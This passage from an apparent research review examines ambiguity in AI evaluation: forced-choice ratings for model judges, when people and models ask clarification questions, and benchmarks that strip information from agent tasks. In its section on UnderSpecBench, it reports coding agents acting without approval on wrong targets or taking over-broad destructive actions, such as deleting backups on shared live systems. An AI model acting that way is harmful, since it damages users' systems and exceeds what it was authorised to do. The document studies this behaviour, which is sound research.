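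The size of the effect may not be typical either. For the toxicity task, the researchers chose comments that people had disagreed about. How a judge handles borderline cases will matter less when most comments are plainly harmless.

### Making the rating task clearer

In a separate simulation with 50 artificial judges, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices do little harm when the task is fully specified, or when people and judges favor the same answers where several seem reasonable. In the joke example, if judge A also picked Yes 80% of the time, it would agree with a person on 68% of the jokes. That is below judge B's 80%, so a shared preference is not always enough in an extreme case like this one.

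When the task was fully specified, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three were when it was underspecified. This is a good reason to clarify the criterion before paying for more raters, although the ratio comes from artificial data and may differ with real raters.

Adding a "Maybe" option is the simplest way to do this, but only if raters use it as instructed. Many annotators in the AmbiSent experiment did not use the "mixed" label as instructed.

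Response sets are also limited because raters can only include answers they have thought of. In the invented example at the start, Ana followed the animal rule and Cem the outdoor rule. Even if they could have given both letters for "The horse is in the kitchen", Ana would have answered only X and Cem only Y. Their response sets would look like a difference of opinion, and nobody would learn that the task had two readings. A requester who wanted to find such readings would do better to have workers search for unclear cases, as Pradhan and colleagues did.

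People and models may also notice different ambiguities, as the researcher and the model did in Imamovic and colleagues' study. A judge could usually predict which answer people choose when they must pick one, but still be poor at predicting all the answers they consider reasonable. Only data from real raters can show how often this happens.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Raters often compare two answers to the same request instead of rating each one separately. Developers use these comparisons to rank models and in human feedback training, where they train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. In a common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

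$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the request is "Write something about penguins", answer A is a poem, and answer B is a short article. The request doesn't specify the kind of text, so raters may accept either answer or disagree about which is better. The table shows the score difference that would reproduce the raters' picks in three invented cases.

| What raters think | Response sets | Picks for the poem | Score difference |
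|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally good, and they pick at random | Everyone accepts both | 50% | 0 |
| Half want a poem and half want an article | Everyone accepts one | 50% | 0 |
| Both are equally good, but they tend to pick the one they read first | Everyone accepts both | 80% | 1.39 |

A developer can't tell from forced picks whether raters have no preference or disagree strongly with each other. A developer who treats both cases as noise would miss that either answer in the middle row disappoints half of the users. In the bottom row, the reward model learns to score the poem as clearly better, although no rater thinks it is. Showing the answers in random order would remove this bias, but raters might still break ties by choosing the longer or more confident answer.

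For comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "Tie" option, which would separate raters who have no preference from those who disagree. It would not resolve the disagreement in the middle row, because those raters have made different assumptions about the request.

Model judges produce many ties when they score answers separately. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score pairs of answers to 5,000 requests and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B.

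| | Five-point scale | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for the answer GPT-4 preferred | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Same score for both | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Higher score for the other answer | 7.4% | 11.7% |

The finer scale broke many of the ties, mostly in favour of GPT-4's choice, but it also led to more contradictions. The ties don't prove that both answers were equally good, since Girrbach and colleagues attribute them to scores that cluster near the top of the scale, and the judge was compared with another model rather than with people. But the way ties are counted greatly changes the judge's error rate, which on the five-point scale would be 49.9% if every tie counted as an error and 7.4% if only contradictions did.

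A judge can also give the same answer different scores on different runs. Girrbach's team had each model score each answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. The most stable models matched their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40% to 50% of the time. One forced rating is therefore a poor record of how a judge rates an answer, and part of the judge's apparent disagreement with people comes from this instability. Guerdan's experiments used ten runs per item to reduce this problem, but repetition alone can't recover the response set.

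### Cost and hedging

According to Guerdan's software guide, response sets take more work when a task has many options, because a rater has to consider each one. For a simple yes-or-no task, they may be easier, because raters don't have to choose between two reasonable answers. Both claims are plausible guesses, since the experiments did not measure raters' time or effort.

More options also require more data. A question with $n$ options has $2^n - 1$ possible response sets, which is 3 for a yes-or-no question and 31 for a five-point scale. The summary ratings originally used a five-point scale, but the dataset had only eight ratings per summary, so the researchers merged the scale into two levels.

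A team that already has forced choices can keep them, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample, and use that sample to estimate the missing response sets for the rest. One version of the experiment did this with about 100 paired ratings. If the team can't collect more ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing full distributions of picks instead of majority labels. In the paper they favour one form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, but in the software guide they recommend the related Jensen–Shannon divergence.

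Another worry is that raters will hedge by selecting every option, which would make the ratings uninformative. The software guide argues that a forced choice only hides uncertainty, while a response set lets the team decide how to handle it. This is a good answer when raters are uncertain, but not when they select everything to save effort or avoid being wrong, because their response sets look the same as those of raters who carefully judged every answer to be reasonable.

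The guide also says that the ranking of judges stays stable even when response sets contain errors. That holds in the simulations, where the human errors were unrelated to the differences between judges, but hedging can make the two related. Suppose a reply is openly insulting, so a careful rater would accept only No as an answer to "Is this reply respectful?". If 30% of the raters hedge by selecting both answers, the human data will show 30% accepting Yes and 100% accepting No.

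| | Accepts Yes | Accepts No | Squared error against careful raters | Squared error against hedging raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Hedging judge | 30% | 100% | 0.09 | 0 |

When raters hedge, the judge that also hedges looks perfect and the careful judge looks worse. Under the paper's mathematics, such reversals can happen when human errors favour one judge over another. A team could detect this problem by including some items that plainly have only one reasonable answer and checking how often raters select more than one.

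## Whether people and models ask about an ambiguous instruction

The raters and coders in most of these experiments had to guess what an unclear instruction meant. In a conversation, a person or a model can also ask a clarification question to find out what whoever gave the task wants. How often they ask is a separate measure from how well they notice ambiguity, because it can be sensible to notice it and guess anyway. For example, if a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet" in a kitchen with two cabinets, opening the wrong one wastes a second or two.

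Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1, recognised ambiguous questions and whether they asked for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of them when told to answer. This gap probably overstates how much ambiguity the models knowingly ignored, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous and the second prompt told them to answer.

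### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that a guess is wrong with probability $p$, that a wrong guess costs $L$ to put right, and that a question costs $c$ and always settles the matter. Guessing costs $pL$ on average, so asking pays when

$$pL > c.$$

The table applies this to someone who is building with blocks on another player's instructions. The costs are invented and in seconds.

| Unclear instruction | Chance of a wrong guess | Time to fix it | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
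|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's perfect" (which block?) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Put one next to it" (left or right?) | 50% | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| "Same on the other side", for a large structure | 30% | 120 | 36 | 10 |
| The same, when earlier instructions suggest a mirror image | 5% | 120 | 6 | 10 |

Only the large structure is worth a question, and only while its meaning is still in real doubt.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general rule. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given current beliefs $b$, and let $b_y$ be the beliefs after hearing answer $y$. A question is worth asking if

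$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c.$$

If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the left side is zero, however ambiguous the instruction is. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this rule, they did at least as well as with the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the value of $c$, and an assistant rarely has information about how much a question burdens a real user. A wrong guess can also interrupt the user, who then has to correct it, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts corrections as well as questions when it measures effort.

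People follow this logic only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people read about situations like the one with the cabinets and rated how likely they were to ask, from 0 to 100. A second possible reading raised the rating by about 20 points. A third made no difference, although it raises the chance of a wrong guess from 1/2 to 2/3 if all are equally likely. Ratings were only about 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Under the formula, uncertainty should matter much more when mistakes are serious, but the second reading added 21 points when they were serious and 19 when they were minor.

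The researchers' other experiment fits the rule better. They asked 125 people how a bartender should reply to "What drinks do you have?" Not knowing what the customer liked made people favour replying with a question when the list of drinks was long, but not when it was short enough to recite. All of these choices were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of a wrong guess or had to wait for an answer.

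### Ambiguous references in a building game

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares people and models using 100 dialogues from a collection recorded in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure but can't build it, and types instructions to the builder, who places the blocks without seeing the target.

Earlier projects had labelled what each expression in the dialogues referred to and which utterances were questions about the task. Madge and colleagues merged the two sets of labels and counted an expression as ambiguous if annotators had recorded at least two things it could refer to. They found 24 ambiguous references to something in the conversation, such as "that", and 16 to something in the game world, such as "the red end".

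The players asked 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions, such as "like that?". But the builders asked about none of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, and only one of the 24 ambiguous references to the conversation came close to being the subject of a later clarification question.

The models read each conversation up to a chosen point and wrote the builder's next reply. The researchers counted all the questions in these replies, and one person judged whether the models had asked about the ambiguity when replying to the 16 ambiguous references in the game world.

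| | Questions in all replies | Relevant questions about the 16 references |
|---|---|---|
| Human builders | – | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown an example of thinking | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

All five differences between the model and the builders favour the model, which suggests that the model is more likely to ask, but the numbers are small. If the two were equally likely to ask, all five would favour the model one time in 32. Llama 3.3 was also the best of six set-ups, which makes a chance result more likely.

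The totals also suggest that the models asked questions very often. The test points were the 400 places where a player had asked something and the 40 ambiguous references. If the totals cover all 440 points and each reply contained at most one question, Llama 3.3 asked at 87% of them. The experiment didn't test the models on clear instructions, so it can't show whether they asked more often when there was a reason to.

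Llama 2 asked more questions after seeing an example of thinking, and Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more. But in that example the builder asks which of three blue blocks the architect means, so the model may have asked more because it copied the example, not because it reasoned.

### "The same thing on the other side"

In one dialogue, the architect watched the builder finish part of the structure and then typed "now the same thing on the other side". The human builder went ahead without asking, so the architect had to explain again and the builder made what Madge and colleagues call an "extensive revision". A question would probably have saved time. Given the same conversation, a model asked whether the instruction meant mirroring the blocks across a particular plane, which it gave in coordinates.

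In another dialogue, the unclear phrase was "the previous one". The builder guessed wrong, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed the mistake. The correction took the architect one short message, about as much effort as answering a question from the builder.

In many of the other cases, asking a question would have been pointless. The ambiguous word was often in a remark such as "that's perfect", and the builder could continue without knowing what "that" referred to. Players did ask when they lacked a detail they needed to build, with questions such as "what color blocks?" and "how should they be oriented".

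### Judgement or setting?

The human builders played live with an architect who could watch each block being placed and object at once, so a builder could test a guess by building it and typing "like that?". The models wrote a single reply and never saw the result. They also had to work out the scene from text, and Madge and colleagues found it hard to convey a sense of perspective to them. "The other side" may therefore have been less clear to a model than to someone looking at the structure.

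More importantly, the models' prompt required them to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required answer format had a field for one. A model could place blocks and ask in the same reply, so asking had no downside. Asking had more of a downside for people, so one would expect their low rate of questions and the models' higher rate even if both judged the ambiguities identically.

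*RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) found the opposite pattern in an experiment with photographs, using questions such as "What color is the bus?" for pictures with several buses. Four people each answered 25 of these questions. They acknowledged the ambiguity in 91% of their replies, about half the time by asking which object was meant and otherwise by describing several. They answered clear questions about the same pictures normally. The best model, GPT-4o, acknowledged the ambiguity in 43.3% of its replies, always by describing several objects.

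This time the people had a hint. Their instructions said that some questions might be hard to understand without context and that the conversation could continue, while the models received only the picture and the question.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used transcripts much as the building-game study did, but did not tell the model to ask questions. Given a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, GPT-3.5 took over one speaker's turns in conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charity donations.

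| | Hint about asking | People who asked | Models that asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building game, 16 references | Models only | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| Photographs | People only | About 45% | 0% |
| Emotional support, all turns | None in the model's prompt | 3.1% | 0% |
| English lessons, all turns | None in the model's prompt | 3.8% | 0.6% |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because most turns in an ordinary conversation need no clarification. But models asked more than people only where their prompt told them to ask questions, which suggests that much of the difference in the building game came from the setting.

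The prompt only partly explains how rarely models ask. When Testoni and colleagues added "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question", GPT-4o acknowledged more ambiguities but still hardly ever asked about them. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models that they must ask if they were unsure which of three coloured grids a person had described. GPT-5-mini asked on 6% of the easy items and 17% of the harder ones. The larger of two Qwen models asked on 24% of both, and the smaller almost never asked.

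GPT-5-mini's questions were fairly well placed. When it had to choose without asking, it was right on 91% of all items but only 71% of those it later asked about. At that 29% error rate, asking a question that settles the matter is worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than 29% of the harm of a mistake. The larger Qwen model's questions were much less useful. Only 42% were relevant, and its accuracy on the items it asked about fell from 78% to 74% after a person answered. The human listeners in the original game could also ask questions, but Ali and colleagues report only their accuracy.

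### Comparisons in the same role

Comparisons can also mislead when people and models have different roles. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that people clarify three times as often as models. In logs from two chat services, 6% of users' turns and 2% of the models' turns contained a clarification. But in a third dataset, where people played the assistant, they also clarified in 2% of their turns. This suggests that part of the threefold gap comes from comparing users with assistants. It doesn't show that human and model assistants are equally good at asking, because the tasks differed between datasets.

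In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had people and models play the same game under the same limits. A captain hunts for hidden ships on a grid and can either fire or ask a partner a yes-or-no question, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots. The 42 human players and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout asked 14 or 15. Despite asking fewer questions, GPT-5 found the ships more accurately than the other two models, which often asked questions whose answers they could already have worked out.

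Asking a question didn't use up a shot, so players had little reason not to ask except the time it took. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, so people may have asked too few. But the captain's instructions were clear and only the ships were hidden, so the game tests how people and models seek information in general, not how they handle an ambiguous task.

Human behaviour isn't a reliable standard for when to ask. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) studied a game in which one person describes a clip-art scene and another draws it. In 2,274 opening instructions, the describer mentioned an object without giving its size. The drawer replied with a clarification question 23% of the time, and 27% of those questions were about size, so only about 6% of the instructions led to a question about the missing size. When the location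 was missing, about 24% of instructions led to a question about it. Some drawers may have expected the detail later, and others may have been happy to guess. A model trained to ask whenever people asked would learn this inconsistency too.

### Effects on the person who answers

A question takes time to answer, but it can also save the other person work. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, for example about which articles they would like to read. Participants reported that answering its questions took less effort than writing a prompt.

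An assistant's questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Everyone received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in other parts.

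The assistant had tailored its answers to what these people told it, so they may have relaxed because the answers suited them, not because it asked questions. Adding a third group that received equally tailored answers without being asked questions would separate these two explanations. Either way, the cost $c$ of a question should include any mistakes that the user would otherwise have caught.

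## Removing information from prompts and agent tasks

The players in the building game faced whatever ambiguities came up, so nobody knows what they would have done with complete instructions. With the deletion method, researchers can compare complete and incomplete instructions on realistic work. They start from a fully specified task, delete chosen information, and keep the files, tools and scoring the same. The drop in success then measures how much the participant depended on the deleted information.

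In one example from Pu and colleagues, the original request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save them in a spreadsheet. The reduced request leaves out the calculation but still includes a column called "Total Earnings". A sensible reader could probably infer the missing calculation, so deleting words doesn't always make a task ambiguous.

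### Requirements left out of prompts

Yang and colleagues applied the method to prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They used GPT-4o to propose requirements for each task, based on developers' existing prompts, failures it predicted, and errors in smaller models' answers. They kept the 60 requirements that at least one of three annotators considered important. A script or a language model then checked each output against the requirements. The language model's checks matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

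GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt didn't state it. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that apply in particular situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

A model can meet an unstated requirement without guessing it, although Yang and colleagues describe the models as guessing. For example, a model that begins every answer with a summary will satisfy a developer who wants one without inferring anything about that developer. The 41.1% therefore measures how often the models' default behavior meets the requirements on this list, and a different list could give a very different figure.

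These habits can change when a developer switches to a new version of the model. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, the models became more than 20% worse at meeting 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that is easy to skim. A developer who tested a prompt on the May version would have had no reason to ask for this.

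Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. This loss of 14 to 19 points is smaller than the 22.6 points lost by leaving a requirement out, so listing every requirement seems better than omitting some at random.

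Leaving out carefully chosen requirements can improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a search program that tried different subsets of the 19 requirements and left about half of the requirements out of the prompt. Llama's average accuracy on all requirements, stated or not, rose by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%, while the other two tasks gained less than two points each. The result suggests that developers can often shorten a prompt without losing accuracy, provided they test which requirements the model already meets without being told.

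### How LHAW deletes information

A missing requirement can do more damage in a long task, because an agent may build many later steps on a wrong assumption. LHAW, the procedure that Pu and colleagues developed for such tasks, has three stages:

1. A language model marks pieces of information in the original request as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the value (guessability).
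2. The model deletes one or two pieces, favouring those with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability), and tidies the wording.
3. Agents attempt the reduced task several times, and the researchers classify the omission by the results.

The name of an output file might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which gives it the highest priority. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder might score 1 and 0.5, for a priority of 0.5.

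An omission is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and others end differently, and benign if every run succeeds. The researchers discard requests that the omission has turned into a different but complete task. For instance, deleting the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users.

The final 285 reduced tasks come from three existing collections. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded, averaged over the models.

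| Collection | Critical, divergent and benign tasks | Complete request | Reduced request | Reduced, with questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 50, 30, 20 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 40, 30, 15 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 31, 34, 35 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Pu and colleagues chose the mix of classes, so these drops don't measure the harm from a typical omission. The office tasks also had a low success rate to begin with, which limited how much questions could help.

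Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the office tasks when the researchers replaced information with vague phrases such as "the file" (19.2% success) than when they deleted it (29.6%). Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas agents may notice that information is missing and ask about it.

### Why the classes depend on the agents

Classifying omissions by what agents do avoids arguments about whether a sentence sounds ambiguous, but it makes the class depend on the agent as well as the omission. If an agent completes a reduced task with probability $p$ on each run, and the researchers run it three times, the omission counts as critical with probability $(1-p)^3$ and as benign with probability $p^3$.

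| Chance of success on one run | Critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 63.0% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 63.0% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27.0% | 72.9% |

The missing information will therefore look critical in about a third of such tests with an agent that can fill the gap 30% of the time, but almost never with a better agent that fills it 90% of the time.

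On the 31 supposedly critical software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 26%, Gemini 3 Flash on 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45%. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 69 of the divergent and benign tasks. Its results match the classes exactly, which suggests that its own runs determined them.

GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, and the whole gain came from tasks it had failed before. It would probably have solved some of those on another attempt even without asking. If the runs in which it failed those tasks also supplied its score without questions, the comparison exaggerates how much questions helped. Using fresh runs for the comparison would remove this bias.

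The classes are more convincing on MCP-Atlas, where no model succeeded on more than 14% of the critical tasks without asking and every model succeeded on more than 40% when it could ask. Even there, the results show only that these five models rarely recovered the missing information, and recovering it may still have been possible.

### Gain per question

When agents could ask, a simulated user (usually GPT-4.1) answered from the original request. Pu and colleagues measured how often each agent asked and how much its questions helped:

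$$\text{gain per question} = \frac{\text{success with questions} - \text{success without}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

On the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over three runs per task, and its success rate rose by 32 percentage points. It needed about six questions for each additional task it solved. GPT-5.2 gained the same 32 points, but it asked questions in 97% of its runs and needed about 14 for each additional task.

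This measure can favour agents that ask too little. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, at 0.24 points, but asked questions in only 18% of its runs. GPT-5.2 gained 0.04 points per question but improved more overall, by 6.5 points to Gemini's 4.8. In a summary of the work, Pu and colleagues call the agents that gain the most per question the strongest. That is true only if answering questions is enough of a burden, since a user who doesn't mind answering would prefer the agent that solves more tasks.

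The agents' instructions also warned that the task might be missing critical information and told them to ask for it, so how often they asked is weak evidence of what they would do without a warning. The number of questions also depended on how the prompt described the user. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive.

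### Wrong targets and over-broad actions

An agent that lacks information may do something harmful rather than simply fail. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old versions of code or undoing a release. They modelled each on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and varied the instruction in three ways:

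- **Intent clarity (four levels):** how explicitly the instruction states the action.
- **Target certainty (four levels):** whether it names one object or uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- **Blast radius (two levels):** whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared live one.

This gives 32 instructions for each kind of task, or 2,208 in total. The system and the correct action stay the same, and the agents can act without anyone's approval.

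A program compares the system's state before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and an over-broad action if the agent did more than the task required. For example, deleting the right file with a command that also removes its backups would be over-broad. A run is a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and neither error occurred.

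| Agent software and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-broad | Either error | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
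| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The error rate in the abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, is calculated only from runs in which the agent took action. Across all runs, the rate is 27.0% to 46.3%. The rates in the table imply that 84% to 95% of wrong-target runs were also over-broad, so the benchmark has few cases in which an agent chose the wrong object but otherwise stayed within its limits.

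Target certainty mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% at the vaguest level. An agent that acts without asking can't avoid a low score at that level, because if four objects fit the description equally well, even the best guesser will be right only a quarter of the time. The agent's main mistake there was acting instead of asking. But even when the target was unique, 31.4% of actions were over-broad, so missing information doesn't explain every error.

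The possible damage barely affected the agents' decisions. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, where a wrong guess does far more damage. People may not be much better. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' hypothetical situations, serious stakes made people only slightly more likely to say they would ask. But those people weren't maintaining live software, and Ji and colleagues didn't have people do the agents' tasks for comparison.

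### The software around the model

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of harnesses, the software that controls what information reaches a model, gives it tools and carries out its commands. The study tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode.

Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. One complete task, for example, was to count the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal only gave the file's location. With three runs of each version, the experiment had 20,160 runs.

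| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents could hardly have done better than the 0% in the last row. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request prohibited opening certain profiles and validation files. The version with missing rules replaced this prohibition with an instruction to use any such material "that appears useful". The scoring still applied the original prohibition, so a person who followed the new instruction would fail too. Because this version added a misleading instruction as well as deleting a rule, we can't tell from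 the 0% what deletion alone would do.

Scores for missing goals were low for a different reason. Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of those runs, but nobody answered, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed. To estimate how agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user would respond to any question, however narrow, by supplying all the missing information.

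The next table shows each combination's average success on the six incomplete versions.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 26.0% | 23.5% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 19.1% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.7% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.6% | 6.9% | 16.2% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 22.6% | 30.6% | 20.6% | 21.2% |

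NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot was the best combination. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw helped DeepSeek-V4 Pro about as much as it hurt GPT-5.6 Sol. An experiment that tests models in only one harness could therefore rank them differently depending on which harness it uses.

The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. In NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Every run had a five-minute limit, so some differences in success may reflect speed rather than how agents handle missing information. DeepSeek-V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 0.1%.

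### Questions before the work begins

Newer models have completed much larger projects after asking a simulated client for the missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance website Upwork, for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. Every task begins with an incomplete request. The agent can ask the simulated client any number of questions before writing the software, but has no further contact after that.

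The implementation score is the share of projects that pass every test. For the clarification score, a separate copy of the agent with the same information answers questions about what the client wanted, so that the questions don't reveal requirements to the agent that writes the software.

| Model | Implementation | Clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 84.0% |
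| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55.0% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.0% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.0% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, the margin of error on each implementation score is about nine or ten points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. The scoring is also strict. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements, but a project failed if it missed even one.

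To measure how much the questions helped, the researchers tested two of the weaker models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of projects with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between the first and third conditions for Luna and 52% for Flash. The failures under complete requirements came from the difficulty of the work. Without that condition, the researchers would have attributed them to missing information.

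The agents seem to have lost more by asking too little than by misunderstanding the answers. When they stopped asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents later gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the fully explained requirements and incomplete answers about a larger share.

However, when Luna and Flash could keep asking questions while they wrote the software, their implementation scores fell to 26% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new information with their earlier assumptions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly finds that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions.

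In SWE-Clar, as in LHAW, the agents had explicit instructions to clarify missing details. SWE-Clar's requirements came from what real clients and freelancers had discussed, which makes them more realistic than details a language model chose to delete. *Buildrix* (2026) goes further by starting with incomplete requests that building engineers wrote themselves. A language model asked the engineers questions until each request was clear, and agents then worked from either the original request or the completed one.

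Agents scored higher with the completed request in 93 of 125 comparisons, lower in 12 and the same in 20. This suggests that incomplete requests also cause problems outside experiments that deliberately delete information. But the comparisons cover only eight tasks. Also, 30% of the model's questions were about how the work would be scored, so some of the improvement may have come from telling agents what would earn points rather than what the engineer needed built.

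### The missing human comparison

None of the five main studies had people attempt the tasks. People chose the important requirements in Yang and colleagues' study and checked materials or labels for UnderSpecBench, AM-Bench and SWE-Clar. Freelancers had worked on the jobs behind SWE-Clar, but nobody scored them on the reconstructed tasks, and their conversations are only weak evidence of how people would do. On average, 69% of the requirements that came up after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and freelancers learned the rest later.

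The studies can still show that missing information causes an agent to fail, because the agent does much better on the same task when the information is present. They can also compare agents with each other. But they can't show whether a failure came from poor judgement or from a request nobody could have completed, or whether a skilled person would have asked questions more often or asked better ones.

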